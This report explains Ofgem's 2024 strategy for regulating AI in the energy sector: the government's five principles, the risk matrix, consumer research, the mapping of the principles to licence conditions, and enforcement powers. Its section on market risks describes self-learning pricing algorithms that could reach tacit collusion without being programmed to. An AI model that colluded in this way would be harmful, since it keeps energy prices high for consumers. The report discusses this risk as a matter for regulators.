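# Ofgem's April 2024 strategic approach to AI in the energy sector

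## What is Ofgem's AI strategy, and why was it written?

"Ofgem's strategic approach to AI" (the strategy) is a policy document of about four pages. The Office of Gas and Electricity Markets (Ofgem), the independent regulator of Great Britain's energy markets and networks, published it on 30 April 2024. In it, Ofgem told the government how it planned to regulate energy companies' use of artificial intelligence. Ofgem concluded that existing law was sufficient, provided that Ofgem added guidance and tools to help companies apply that law.

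The strategy is four pages long and has little room to explain Ofgem's position. Most of the reasoning is in a much longer document, *Use of AI within the energy sector call for input* (2024), which Ofgem published on 4 April 2024. It invited comments on Ofgem's early findings about AI and on what Ofgem proposed to do next.

### What Ofgem is for, and what rules it works with

Ofgem issues the licences that energy suppliers, network operators and generators need to operate. It writes the licence conditions, checks that companies meet them and takes action against those that do not. The UK government's *Ofgem Review* (2026) traces the regulator to the Utilities Act 2000, which merged the separate offices for gas and electricity.

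Ofgem's principal objective, which outranks the many other duties Parliament has given it, is to protect the interests of current and future gas and electricity consumers. Ofgem explains that those interests are taken as a whole and include secure gas and electricity supplies and the government meeting its legal obligation to reach net zero by 2050. Ofgem should pursue the objective by promoting competition where appropriate, but it must first consider whether another approach would protect consumers better.

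Under this objective, consumers' interests include net zero and security of supply as well as low bills and good service. Ofgem's purpose therefore covers not only chatbots and billing software but also software that customers never see, such as tools that help to balance a grid full of wind and solar power.

The single objective still stands, but it may not last. In April 2026 the UK government announced that three objectives of equal legal status would replace it: the interests of existing and future consumers, net zero, and growth. It argued that a single overriding objective can be self-defeating, for example when a regulator keeps today's bills down by delaying network investment that consumers must pay more for later. The change needs legislation. Ministers introduced the UK Parliament's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026) on 4 November 2026, and the End Fuel Poverty Coalition's *Energy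 Independence Bill introduced into Parliament* (2026) lists a new consumer protection objective for Ofgem among its measures. The bill's second reading, the first Commons debate on its general principles, did not begin until 2 December, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy Secretary to protect Britain from “broken” energy system* (2026).

Ofgem regulates the energy sector through several layers of rules. The top layer is legislation, chiefly the Gas Act 1986 and the Electricity Act 1989, along with competition law, consumer complaints rules and the cyber security regulations of 2018. The Electricity Act prohibits certain activities unless a company has a licence or an exemption. This prohibition gives force to the next layer, the licence conditions, which a company holding a licence (a licensee) must obey. Some of these are standard licence conditions, which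 bind every holder of that type of licence.

Licences in turn require companies to join or comply with industry codes, which are detailed agreements among many parties about access to the gas and electricity networks and trading in energy markets. The codes cover even routine matters, such as how a household switches supplier. Guidance sits below the codes and explains how Ofgem interprets the binding rules. Companies can also seek certification to technical standards from bodies such as the British Standards Institute. Several network companies are certified to the standard on consumer vulnerability, but such standards are outside Ofgem's remit.

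Wholesale trading is a partial exception to this scheme. Its rules against market abuse, known as REMIT, apply even to traders without a licence, though these traders must register before they trade.

Two features of this structure explain much of the strategy. First, many of the rules are outcomes-based, meaning that they set the result a company must achieve and let it choose the method. Ofgem describes the framework as agnostic about the technology that licensees use. A supplier therefore has the same obligations to its customers whether they deal with a person or a program. Second, Ofgem can write guidance itself, which is faster than waiting for Parliament to pass a new statute. A regulator facing a fast-moving technology therefore has a practical reason to start at the bottom layer.

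### The white paper and its five principles

Government policy helped set the starting point for Ofgem's strategy. On 29 March 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a white paper, a formal statement of government policy, on how the UK would regulate AI. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* describes a patchwork in which AI falls under many regulators with no common approach. Businesses had told the government that this left them uncertain about the rules.

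DSIT's remedy was to issue five principles and ask existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors, using the powers they already had. It decided against both an AI act and a new AI regulator to enforce it. It argued that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to later advances, and that a new regulator would probably conflict with the existing expert ones.

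In DSIT's definitions, slightly simplified, the principles are these:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems should work securely and reliably throughout their life cycle, and the organisations involved should continually identify, assess and manage the risks.
- **Transparency and explainability:** the relevant people should receive appropriate information about an AI system, such as when and why a company uses it, and should be able to understand how it reaches decisions, to a degree that fits the risk.
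- **Fairness:** AI systems should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly against individuals or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance:** organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI effectively, with clear lines of responsibility at every stage.
- **Contestability and redress:** people should be able to contest an AI decision or outcome that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

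No act of Parliament obliged regulators to follow the principles. DSIT also said that its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress for the time being, so energy customers gained nothing new to rely on in a dispute. DSIT expected to legislate later for a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, unless experience showed that the duty was unnecessary.

DSIT also wanted regulators to assess uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It argued that not every application of AI in critical infrastructure should be classed as high risk, because some, such as spotting superficial scratches on machinery, carry relatively little risk. By this reasoning, software running on an electricity grid is not high risk merely because the grid is critical infrastructure. DSIT said regulators should also consider the benefits lost when a useful system goes unused.

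The scheme's weakness is that its five principles, which cover hospitals, banks and gas pipelines alike, are too general to mean much until someone works out what they require in each setting. DSIT left that to the regulators. It expected them to apply the principles to AI uses within their remits, issue guidance on how the principles fit with existing law, and work together where their remits overlap. Regulators would have to use their judgement where two principles conflict. For instance, checking whether an algorithm is fair may require sensitive personal data about the people it affects. Some regulators had already told the government that they might lack the statutory basis to consider the principles.

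DSIT identified AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, but let regulators develop definitions for their own domains. Ofgem borrowed a definition from the National Cyber Security Centre instead of using those characteristics. Under this definition, AI means computer systems that perform tasks usually requiring human intelligence. It looks broader than DSIT's, because Ofgem counts rule-based systems as a narrow kind of AI, and a program that follows fixed rules is neither very adaptive nor very autonomous.

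### The ministers' request

DSIT took comments on the white paper until 21 June 2023, according to its *AI regulation* page. The UK government replied formally in February 2024 with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which has the same main title as the white paper. The government kept the non-statutory approach but promised to keep the matter under review. It also announced that it had written to a number of regulators asking each to publish an update on its strategic approach to AI by 30 April 2024. Ofgem was one of thirteen regulators on the main list, which also included the Bank of England, the Health and Safety Executive and the schools inspectorate Ofsted.

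DSIT and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) wrote jointly to Ofgem, according to *Ofgem's Strategic Approach to AI in the Energy Sector*, Phillips's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State at DSIT, wrote alone to the communications regulator Ofcom on 1 February. The letter to the competition authority, *Letter from DSIT and DBT Secretaries of State* (Donelan and Badenoch, 2024), is dated 14 February. The opening passages of these last two letters are nearly the same, so the Ofcom letter is a fair guide to what ministers wanted from all the regulators they wrote to.

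Respondents to the white paper had asked for detail on how regulators would interpret the principles in practice, according to *Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to the Office of Communications* (Donelan, 2024). This detail would allow industry to prepare, government to coordinate, and civil society to look for gaps. Donelan requested an update rather than ordering one. An annex suggested topics to cover, but Donelan acknowledged that an independent regulator was best placed to decide the form and substance of its own update.

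It would be easy to conclude that Ofgem wrote its strategy because ministers told it to. That is only partly right. The UK government noted in the same February document that Ofgem was already working on an AI strategy, for publication later in the year. Ofgem had also named engagement with the energy sector on AI as an important activity in its draft work programme for 2024 to 2025. The letter, then, seems to have fixed the date and the audience of a project that was already under way. The white paper is the better candidate for its cause. Ofgem presents its whole approach as a response to the white paper, and it expected DSIT's Office for AI to measure how well it guided the sector. (The government had in fact announced in February that it was dropping that office's separate name.)

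The AI Standards Hub's *Ofgem’s strategic approach to AI* (2024) lists the publication date as 30 April, the day of the deadline. On 1 May the UK government collected the updates from all thirteen regulators on one page, *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024).

### The two documents of April 2024

The call for input is by far the more substantial of the two, with a contents list that runs to page 66. techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, hosts a full copy. The document reports Ofgem's "discovery work", which an internal AI taskforce carried out in consultation with other regulators, government departments, companies, consumer representatives and academics. The taskforce compared the five principles with energy law and gathered examples of AI in use, some from innovation projects that Ofgem funds through its price controls on network companies. It also built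 a risk matrix, a grid for rating risks, and drafted recommendations.

The document follows roughly the same order. It covers the background and the comparison with energy law, then spends about six pages on the benefits of AI and more than twenty on its risks, which Ofgem divides into risks to consumers, markets, companies and sustainability. The recommendations come next, followed by two appendices containing the British Standards Institute's matching of technical standards to the principles and worked examples of how the principles correspond to energy rules. Ofgem includes questions for readers along the way. Readers answer those on the legal analysis with a yes or a no, and only those who disagree need to give reasons.

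The strategy condenses this material into a reply to ministers. It begins with AI's potential to transform the energy sector, and Phillips highlights its prediction that AI could play an important part in decarbonisation. Ofgem used the white paper's five principles as the basis for an AI policy framework that it was still developing. According to the strategy, Ofgem had mapped the principles, drawn up a risk matrix and prepared case studies, but the analysis itself is in the call for input. The strategy repeats Ofgem's position from earlier that month on the central question of whether the law needs to change. According to the call for input, an initial review suggested that "existing regulation is adequate to capture use of AI". The strategy ends with a short list of next steps, including guidance for the sector.

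The word "initial" matters because Ofgem gave ministers its view of the law before it had finished collecting comments from the companies, charities and academics it had consulted. The call for input closed seventeen days later, on 17 May 2024, according to Ofgem's subsequent *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation*. The first of the next steps Phillips lists is to analyse the findings from the call for input and update the approach to regulating AI.

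## What benefits and risks did Ofgem see in AI?

In the call for input, Ofgem sorted the uses of AI in energy by how close they were to everyday operation. Companies in Britain or abroad were already using AI to answer customers, assist staff, forecast renewable generation, detect cyber threats, schedule maintenance and improve digital twins, which are computer models that mirror physical equipment.

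Other uses were still projects, including planning networks, forecasting faults, inspecting equipment automatically, balancing supply and demand, and identifying customers in vulnerable situations. Future uses included autonomous energy trading and AI agents that act for consumers. Ofgem also listed artificial general intelligence as a future use, while conceding that it was not a use in itself. The boundaries between the categories were loose, as predictive maintenance counted as a future use although forecasting faults was already a project.

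Simple, low-stakes uses of AI had come into operation fastest. They needed either readily available data or a foundation model, a large pre-trained AI system that companies can adapt to many tasks. These models save companies much of the cost of building their own AI, but they sometimes generate false information, so Ofgem wanted a knowledgeable person to check any output that could affect consumers. Complex uses were much harder to introduce if failure would have serious consequences or little data was available.

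Unfortunately, the most valuable uses tended to be of this harder kind. Ofgem thought AI would have most impact where it worked across the whole energy system, and gave solar forecasting as an example. Solar output is uncertain, so the grid's operator pays for spinning reserve, which is generators that are already running and can quickly make up a shortfall. Better forecasts reduce the amount of reserve needed and its carbon emissions. Ofgem said only that this "may have already reduced" emissions. Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026), citing a review led by Lucy Yu, the government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, later reported that the start-up Open Climate Fix had halved solar forecasting errors for the National Energy System Operator, saving an estimated £30 million a year in reserve costs.

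Most system-wide uses of AI need data from across the energy system, but in many cases it was unavailable. The data that did exist was often incompatible with other data or too inaccurate to use. Ofgem was trying to improve the data through its Data Best Practice Guidance, but warned that poor data would probably prevent valuable uses of AI.

By June 2026 companies had started using AI in some of the harder areas. Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026) lists system balancing, trading, pricing and billing among the areas where they increasingly deploy it. However, Yu's *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026) called its use "partial rather than systemic" and found that data was still a constraint.

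### The risk matrix

Ofgem treated risk as a combination of how likely something is to go wrong and how serious the result would be. It rated each combination in a matrix to help companies decide how much care a proposed use of AI needs.

| Likelihood of failure | Minor inconvenience to a few people | Significant inconvenience to a large number of people | Major inconvenience to most people | Harm to personal safety or fundamental rights, or a serious risk to national security or infrastructure |
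|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected under normal conditions | High | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Expected some of the time | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Not likely under normal conditions | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
| Possible but very unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | High |

A system's row in the table depends on its design and surroundings. Ofgem expected autonomous, complex and adaptive AI to fail more often, especially in changing conditions. Rule-based or explainable AI in a stable setting would be in a lower row.

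Ofgem's worked example is an AI system that helps balance supply and demand on the national electricity grid. If the system failed, the grid could become unstable and customers could lose power. Ofgem rated this risk high or very high, depending on the consequence.

If the power cut would endanger people's safety, it falls in the last column. Making failure less likely lowers the rating only in the bottom row, from very high to high. To lower it further, engineers must reduce the harm a failure would do. Ofgem suggested designing the system so that a failure affects fewer customers. A very unlikely failure would rate medium if it caused major inconvenience to most people, and low if it caused significant inconvenience to a large number.

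However, limiting the number of customers may not always be enough, because the last column depends on the kind of harm, regardless of how many people it affects. A local power cut that stopped someone's medical equipment at home would arguably still belong in that column.

Serious harm to a few people is also hard to place in the matrix, because the severity of the harm and the number of people affected rise together in the first three columns. For example, a billing error that pushed a few dozen households into debt has no obvious place. Ofgem did not attach numbers to phrases such as "some of the time" and "most people", so two companies could reasonably give the same software different ratings.

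### Consumers: unfairness that is hard to detect

Ofgem then examined AI's risks from four perspectives, starting with consumers. It thought AI could improve service and help identify unfair outcomes, but could also exclude some customers or treat them with bias if used badly. Citizens Advice took up this concern in its *Use of AI within the energy sector call for input response*, pointing to AI's effects in other markets on people with protected characteristics, such as race or disability.

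Engineers can build systems that detect and handle engineering failures, but a company may not recognise that its AI is treating people unfairly. Ofgem also found unfairness difficult to define beyond phrases such as "cause no deliberate harm". That phrase would leave out much of the problem, because a biased system can cause unintended harm.

The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) gives the example of software that looks for households able to shift their electricity use. The software may favour areas with many smart meters, because it can measure the results there. Areas with few smart meters would then keep losing out through many small decisions that are hard to notice or challenge.

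In response, Ofgem asked for a detailed analysis of each application as well as a general definition of fairness. It listed good practice such as using representative training data and testing for unintended consequences. It also wanted companies to be open with people from the start about their use of AI and data and any right to opt out. Ofgem compared this to a social contract that might go further than the law requires.

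### Markets: how algorithms could keep prices high

The main market risk was tacit collusion, in which companies keep prices high without any agreement. If two suppliers charge the same price and one cuts it, that supplier gains customers until the other responds. The cut may be profitable if the response takes weeks, but if the other supplier's software matches it within seconds, the first supplier gains almost no customers and both earn less per customer. Each therefore has a reason to keep its price high, even though they have never been in contact.

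Norton Rose Fulbright's *OECD workshop addresses algorithms and collusion issues* explains that authorities traditionally need some proof of direct or indirect contact to establish an illegal agreement, so tacit collusion normally falls outside competition law. Tacit collusion is easiest in transparent markets with few sellers and near-identical products. Energy meets the last condition, since one supplier's electricity is the same as another's.

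Ofgem drew on *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017), a background note for a discussion at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. In the passage Ofgem quotes, the OECD finds that algorithms have ambiguous effects on some features of markets. They have done more to change how transparent a market is and how often companies interact, both of which raise competition concerns. In a later paper, the OECD describes the particular threat from self-learning algorithms, which may arrive at collusion without being programmed to. It adds that competition authorities have since found that algorithms can harm competition in other ways.

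This makes collusion plausible in energy markets, but Ofgem cited no case of it there. Its example of algorithms distorting a market was the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices. The crash is better evidence that automated trading can be unstable than that it can keep prices high.

Ofgem listed two existing remedies, both of which come into play after a problem has appeared. A market study can lead to non-binding recommendations. A market investigation can go further and impose changes on how companies behave or how the market is structured. Ofgem also listed three more interventionist options:

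- adapting merger control, which can stop a market from becoming too concentrated in the first place
- auditing companies' models, algorithms, data and decisions
- reconsidering how the law treats agreements and tacit collusion

Ofgem did not choose between them. It warned that intervention might harm competition more than it helped, and said it was exploring the issue with the Competition and Markets Authority.

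Ofgem was also concerned that different countries' AI rules could clash, because Britain trades power with Europe through interconnectors and buys AI services from international companies.

### Companies: boards, suppliers and cyber attacks

Ofgem placed ultimate responsibility for a company's use of AI with its board. Participants in a February 2024 workshop discussed a division of responsibilities in which boards would set the strategy and managers would need to understand the important risks and biases of the systems they deployed. They also suggested appointing a board member with expertise in AI, ethics and consumer interests, and finding a simple way to explain the worst that could happen.

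Good governance inside a company has limited effect when much of the technology comes from outside. Ofgem described the AI supply chain as highly complex and not always transparent. For example, an energy supplier might buy a chatbot that one company built on another company's model. If the chatbot misled a customer, the supplier might struggle to find out why. Ofgem wanted contracts to provide for challenges and redress, and said the sector needed clarity about who is liable.

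For engineering uses, companies could rely on established safety practice, including international standards for systems that must fail safely. Ofgem thought equally robust safeguards would be difficult to build for AI that analyses markets or deals with consumers. It suggested testing prototypes of these systems and watching for signs of harm after launch.

Companies could use AI to automate and strengthen their defences against cyber attacks at relatively low cost, and some were already doing so. Attackers could also use AI, or target a company's AI system to disrupt energy supplies. Ofgem recommended making AI part of existing work on cyber resilience. Because many other industries faced similar challenges, it was also working with partners on an approach that would cover several sectors.

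The UK government has since warned that if the system operator and major generators all relied on one cloud provider, a single service failure could spread across the energy system. A company cannot detect this risk by checking only its own software.

### Sustainability: AI's own energy and water use

Ofgem's fourth perspective was the environmental impact of AI itself. Ofgem cited a forecast that global demand for AI could require 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water withdrawals in 2027, about half of what the UK withdraws in a year. It also cited the consultancy Gartner's prediction that by 2025 AI would use more energy than the human workforce unless the industry adopted sustainable practices.

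Both were forecasts made at the time about AI worldwide. They don't show how much energy or water British energy companies' AI would use, which Ofgem would need to know to judge the risk in its own sector. Concern about the wider trend has continued, and the World Economic Forum's *How AI and power systems are rewriting each other's rules* (2026) reports that data centres' electricity demand could double by 2030.

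Ofgem noted that companies could reduce the impact through their choice of data centre and how they train models. AI could also save energy elsewhere, for example by moving demand away from peak hours. Ofgem advised companies to explain what AI would offer over other technologies before using it.

### What consumers thought

Ofgem had promised research on how consumers felt about AI in energy. The fieldwork took place in June 2024, after Ofgem had published the strategy. The research company Thinks Insight & Strategy ran three two-hour workshops with 36 household energy customers, twelve each from England, Wales and Scotland. Participants completed a short exercise about their existing views, then discussed twelve scenarios, ranging from chatbots to software that adjusts a home's heating as prices change.

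Ofgem's *Understanding consumer attitudes on AI use in the energy sector* (2024) describes its findings as "indicative only" because the sample was small. This caution applies most to the findings about older and less digitally confident people, since only two participants were over 70 and only six had low digital confidence.

Participants broadly accepted AI in energy. Their greatest fear was that it might interrupt supplies or damage networks, though they had no firm view on whether AI was more or less likely to do this than human operators. They were comfortable with AI answering simple questions about tariffs, but most did not want it to handle complaints or requests for financial help.

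Participants objected to AI handling complaints, which adds a concern to Ofgem's own list of mostly systems that fail or treat people unfairly. They wanted a person to hear and acknowledge their complaint and considered it disrespectful to be passed to a machine, so a more accurate chatbot would not remove their objection.

Ofgem had listed identifying vulnerable customers among its promising AI projects. Participants in the research liked the idea that AI could offer help to people too embarrassed to ask, but they worried that it would overlook someone who needed support, or that others would give it false information to get help they were not entitled to.

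Participants disagreed about how suppliers would handle disputed bills if they used AI. Younger participants mostly assumed that suppliers would have adequate checks in place. Some older and less digitally confident participants feared that suppliers would treat an AI-generated bill as beyond dispute, leaving customers to find hard evidence against it. Participants wanted a human to handle these disputes and take responsibility for mistakes.

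People also wanted control over AI in their own homes. They liked the idea of software that cuts heating when electricity is expensive, as long as they could override it, opt out or set a minimum temperature. One participant, whose son has autism, did not want such a system at all, because the family puts the heating on whenever the house is cold.

Ofgem found less agreement about openness than its earlier advice to companies might suggest. Most participants thought companies had a duty to say when they were using AI, particularly in customer service. Some, mainly older or less digitally confident people, felt that a notice at every interaction would only give them more to worry about. Participants favoured a public web page as a compromise, for anyone who wanted to know more.

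## How did Ofgem match the AI principles to energy law, and why did it seek no new powers?

Ofgem compared existing law with the five AI principles before telling ministers that the law was adequate. In the call for input, it looked at how far energy, competition, consumer protection and cyber security law already covered each principle. It also asked whether the rules needed clarifying or extending, and whether any of them discouraged companies from adopting AI.

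Ofgem labelled each AI principle's mapping to the existing rules as direct or indirect. A mapping is direct if the principle matches part of the rules outright, and indirect if no rule matches it but one can be interpreted to cover it.

| Principle | Direct mapping | Indirect mapping | Issues Ofgem recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | No | Yes | Duties along the supply chain; overlap with health and safety law; monitoring |
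| Transparency | Yes | No | What companies should disclose about a system's workings, design and decisions; monitoring |
| Explainability | No | No | As for transparency |
| Fairness | Yes | No | Tacit collusion; overlap with data protection, equality and human rights law; monitoring |
| Accountability and governance | No | Yes | Responsibility, auditability and liability; monitoring |
| Contestability and redress | Yes | No | Whether consumers know how to seek redress; overlap with other regulators |

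A "No" for indirect mapping matters only where the direct mapping is also "No". Both are "No" for explainability, which DSIT had paired with transparency, because Ofgem found no energy rule that requires a company to be able to explain how its software reaches decisions.

Technical standards did not fill this gap. The British Standards Institute's list for Ofgem included a standard on explaining machine learning models, but that standard was still a draft in March 2024.

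The gap also weakens the "Yes" for contestability. Suppose a supplier's software rejects a household's request for a payment plan. The household can complain, but it will struggle to argue its case if nobody at the supplier knows the reason.

### Fairness: the direct example

Ofgem published detailed reasoning for only two principles, and used fairness as its example of one that maps directly to energy law. DSIT's fairness principle covers legal rights, unfair discrimination and unfair market outcomes, so Ofgem needed several rules to match it.

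For customers, Ofgem relied on two standard licence conditions (SLCs) in the electricity supply licence. SLC 0 requires suppliers to treat households fairly, and SLC 0A does the same for microbusinesses. Both set standards for how suppliers behave, provide information and run customer service. SLC 0 also covers how suppliers identify people in vulnerable situations and respond to their needs.

Neither condition mentions AI, but Ofgem did not see this as a problem because the conditions and the AI principle both concern whether people get a fair outcome. If a supplier's debt collection software put more pressure on vulnerable customers because they gave in sooner, the supplier would already have broken SLC 0, and Ofgem would not need a rule about algorithms. SLC 0 also covers a domestic supplier's representatives, although Ofgem did not discuss whether a software developer could count as one.

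For markets, Ofgem cited competition law. The Competition Act 1998 prohibits anti-competitive agreements and the abuse of a dominant position. The Enterprise Act 2002 allows Ofgem to study a market itself or refer it to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) if Ofgem reasonably suspects that something is restricting competition. REMIT requires wholesale traders to support open and fair competition. Ofgem also noted that licences for activities such as distribution, transmission and generation contain conditions against discrimination.

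Ofgem qualifies the "Yes" in its table in its written conclusion. It found that "many of the aspects" of fairness map directly onto energy rules, but other regulators are responsible for equality and human rights.

### Accountability: the indirect example

Ofgem's example of an indirect mapping uses two more conditions of the electricity supply licence. SLC 4A requires a supplier to maintain robust internal capability, systems and processes so that it can serve customers, identify and reduce likely risks of harm to them, and obey the law. To do this, it must have sufficient control over the assets it needs to run its business, including IT systems. SLC 4C requires it to have fit and proper people in positions of significant managerial responsibility or influence.

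An AI system is an IT system, so a supplier must have sufficient control over any AI it relies on to run its business. The mapping holds if "sufficient control" amounts to effective governance and accountability. SLC 4C also supports it if fit and proper management amounts to effective oversight by senior managers. Ofgem stated both conditions but did not argue that either was met.

The two supply licence conditions may not satisfy DSIT's accountability principle when a supplier buys AI from someone else. The principle calls for clear lines of accountability across the whole life cycle, including the stages before the supplier bought the system. A supplier may control a chatbot in the sense that it can switch it off, yet know little about how the developer trained it. An honest and competent manager may also fail to understand a model's weaknesses. Because both conditions come from the supply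 licence, the example does not show how the principle would apply to a network company that uses AI to run part of the grid.

The call for input gives no comparable reasoning for the other principles. On safety, Ofgem simply said that its established approach already covered all participants and technologies. It did not match the provisions of the cyber security regulations or the complaints rules to the principles.

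Ofgem considered the existing routes to redress adequate for contestability. Customers who suspect that AI has treated them unfairly can complain to their supplier and then go to the Energy Ombudsman, Citizens Advice or the Information Commissioner's Office, depending on the complaint, according to Ofgem's *Understanding AI in the energy sector*.

These routes do not guarantee a remedy. In its April 2026 review of Ofgem, the UK government reported that the ombudsman could not enforce its decisions when a supplier delayed or failed to provide a remedy. The ombudsman can refer problems to Ofgem, but Ofgem deals with systemic failures rather than individual cases. The government was consulting on stronger powers for the ombudsman.

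### Why Ofgem thought existing law was enough

Ofgem argued that although AI is relatively new, many of the regulatory issues around it are not. Suppliers could mistreat customers and traders could manipulate markets long before they had AI. Many energy rules are outcomes-based, so they apply whether or not AI caused the breach. For example, a supplier is still responsible for an unfair bill if its software produced it.

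Ofgem also chose not to write detailed rules for AI because such rules would have to account for every eventuality, which is very difficult while the technology is still developing. It preferred to let companies decide how to manage the risks, and expected guidance to reduce the need for formal intervention.

This is a good argument where the harm is visible and a licensee is responsible for it. For example, if a supplier's chatbot gives thousands of customers the wrong tariff, a special rule on chatbots would add little to the supplier's duty to treat customers fairly.

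Ofgem sought no new powers and chose to issue guidance in 2024, but it could still make binding rules on AI by changing licence conditions, which doesn't require an act of Parliament. It must consult for 28 days and then normally wait another 56 before a change takes effect, so a binding rule would take at least twelve weeks, plus the time to draft it and consider the responses.

### What Ofgem can do to a company that breaks the rules

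Ofgem can fine a licensee up to 10% of its turnover for a breach. This cap covers the penalty and any consumer redress combined, according to the UK government.

If Ofgem needs to stop harm quickly, it can issue a provisional order, which takes effect immediately but lapses unless Ofgem confirms it within three months. Ofgem can use one to stop a supplier from taking on new customers, for example, or presumably to make it suspend a faulty AI billing system. In less urgent cases, Ofgem can make a final order after consulting for at least 21 days. A company that disobeys either kind of order may face a court injunction or lose its licence.

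Ofgem used these powers after suppliers broke the rules on forcing customers to have prepayment meters. It required the suppliers to provide £18.6 million in compensation and debt write-offs to 40,000 customers, an average of £465 each.

Ofgem's powers are weaker under general consumer law, which also applies to companies without an energy licence. Ofgem must ask a court to establish a breach, as the CMA explained in its response to the government's call for evidence on Ofgem. Courts can now impose fines in these cases, but Ofgem cannot.

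### Where the existing powers run out

Ofgem concluded that it appeared to have sufficient powers to deal with important AI risks "when detected". That qualification matters a great deal because Ofgem also warned that its current approaches might not detect breaches involving AI. It recorded monitoring as an issue for every principle except contestability.

Complaints will not reveal every problem. A customer who gets a worse offer than a neighbour has no reason to complain unless they see the neighbour's offer. Ofgem also has limited resources and concentrates on severe or widespread breaches, so it rarely pursues minor ones, even when they are clear. Software that costs many households a few pounds each could escape attention because each case looks minor.

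Ofgem also has limited time to impose a penalty linked to an order. It must give notice of the penalty within three months of making a final order or confirming a provisional one. The UK government found that this deadline often forces Ofgem to choose between stopping harm quickly and taking time to establish the facts. The choice would probably be harder if Ofgem had to work out how an algorithm had treated thousands of customers.

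The AI supply chain poses a different problem because Ofgem can penalise an energy supplier that uses a harmful system, but the system's developer may not hold a licence. The supplier can try to recover its losses through its contract with the developer, although a small supplier may have little bargaining power against a large technology company. As well as clarity on liability, Ofgem called for "effective measures" to regulate the AI supply chain, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that existing regulation was adequate.

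Licensees sometimes cannot choose the organisations they depend on. Energy UK's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in the energy sector guidance* (2025) gives the example of the bodies that run the industry codes. Licensees must work with these bodies and may have no control over their use of AI, but could suffer serious consequences if it goes wrong. Energy UK, the industry's trade association, wanted Ofgem to hold the bodies to similar standards once they are licensed under planned reforms.

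Tacit collusion may be legal, since it involves no agreement to prohibit and the ban on abuse of dominance may not apply if no supplier is dominant. Ofgem could still refer the market to the CMA without proof that anyone broke the law. So although Ofgem answered "Yes" to a direct mapping for fairness, the law may not prohibit one of the main ways AI could produce unfair market outcomes.

Other harms are illegal, but Ofgem does not enforce the relevant law. A debt collection model that was biased against disabled people could breach the supply licence, equality law and data protection law, each enforced by a different regulator. Ofgem acknowledged that energy regulation did not fully cover every risk, and it worked with the other regulators on the comparison. The law may well be enough in such a case, but the regulators still have to agree who will act.

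### The statutory AI duty

DSIT proposed a statutory duty for regulators to have due regard to the five AI principles. The duty would have governed how Ofgem used its existing powers over companies, but would not have given it new ones. It would not have raised the maximum fine or allowed Ofgem to regulate AI developers.

Ofgem's taskforce was planning for this duty in April 2024, but the duty does not appear to have become law. The UK government's April 2026 description of recent changes to Ofgem's duties listed a stronger net zero duty from 2023 and a growth duty from 2024, but nothing on AI. The government also planned to reduce the number of duties.

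The growth duty requires Ofgem to consider how its decisions affect business growth and the burden of regulation. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) cites this duty as a reason for following the government's pro-innovation approach. The law therefore requires Ofgem to weigh the burden of AI rules on business, but apparently not to consider the AI principles. Ofgem's principal objective is still to protect consumers, which limits the effect of this imbalance.

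### Should companies have to do more?

Citizens Advice wanted Ofgem to consider rules modelled on the financial sector's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether they are doing so. It argued that such rules could keep pace with technical advances and provide for adequate monitoring of AI's effects on consumers.

This proposal addresses the main weakness in Ofgem's position. Suppliers hold the data on how their software treats different customers, so they are better placed than Ofgem or any individual customer to notice a pattern. Requiring suppliers to look for one would make Ofgem less dependent on complaints.

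The UK government considered and rejected a consumer duty for the whole energy sector in its 2026 review. Responses were mixed, and many respondents feared a significant burden on businesses. Several also thought the duty could duplicate the existing standards of conduct. The government found too little evidence that the benefits would justify the burden, and expected more outcomes-based regulation to achieve similar improvements.

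The objection about duplication is reasonable for the basic duty to treat customers fairly, but less convincing for monitoring. SLC 4A already requires suppliers to identify likely risks of harm, which is different from measuring how an AI system has affected different groups of customers.

Energy UK took the opposite position in its February 2025 response to Ofgem's draft guidance on AI. It agreed with Ofgem that licensees should face no new requirements or specific AI reporting "at this time", and asked Ofgem to say so explicitly in the final guidance. It also wanted Ofgem to confirm that failure to follow the guidance would not by itself lead to enforcement.

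Energy UK unsurprisingly supported adding no new requirements, since its members would have to pay for them. But without AI reporting, Ofgem has less information for detecting breaches.

Energy UK's concern about unlicensed companies deserves more weight. If Ofgem later made the guidance enforceable, it could act only against licensees. Unlicensed companies could ignore the guidance, which would put licensees at a disadvantage and increase the risk to consumers. Some Energy UK members also wanted Ofgem to distinguish more clearly between simple automation and AI.

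### What changed in 2026

In May 2026 Ofgem restated its position that, "based on our current understanding", the regulatory framework was appropriate to govern the use of AI. It cited treating consumers fairly and operational capability, the subjects of SLC 0 and SLC 4A, as examples of existing obligations. It added that its approach might change as the technology and its effects evolved.

The same guidance states that AI systems cannot be fully tested or explained. Its new material on explainability is only good practice, so it does not create the binding rule that was missing in 2024.

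The government's review of Ofgem, published a month earlier, proposed more substantial changes. It justified the new powers by pointing to other problems, such as rogue traders and supplier failures, but several would matter for AI:

- **More time to investigate:** Ofgem would have 15 months for the whole process from an order to a penalty.
- **Action against related companies:** Ofgem could pursue a company in the same corporate group as a licensee if it had directly caused the licensee's breach. This could cover a parent company that runs its supplier's billing software, but not an independent AI developer.
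- **Personal accountability:** companies could have to name senior managers who are accountable for areas such as customer service. This would match the accountability principle more closely than the current rule on fit and proper managers.
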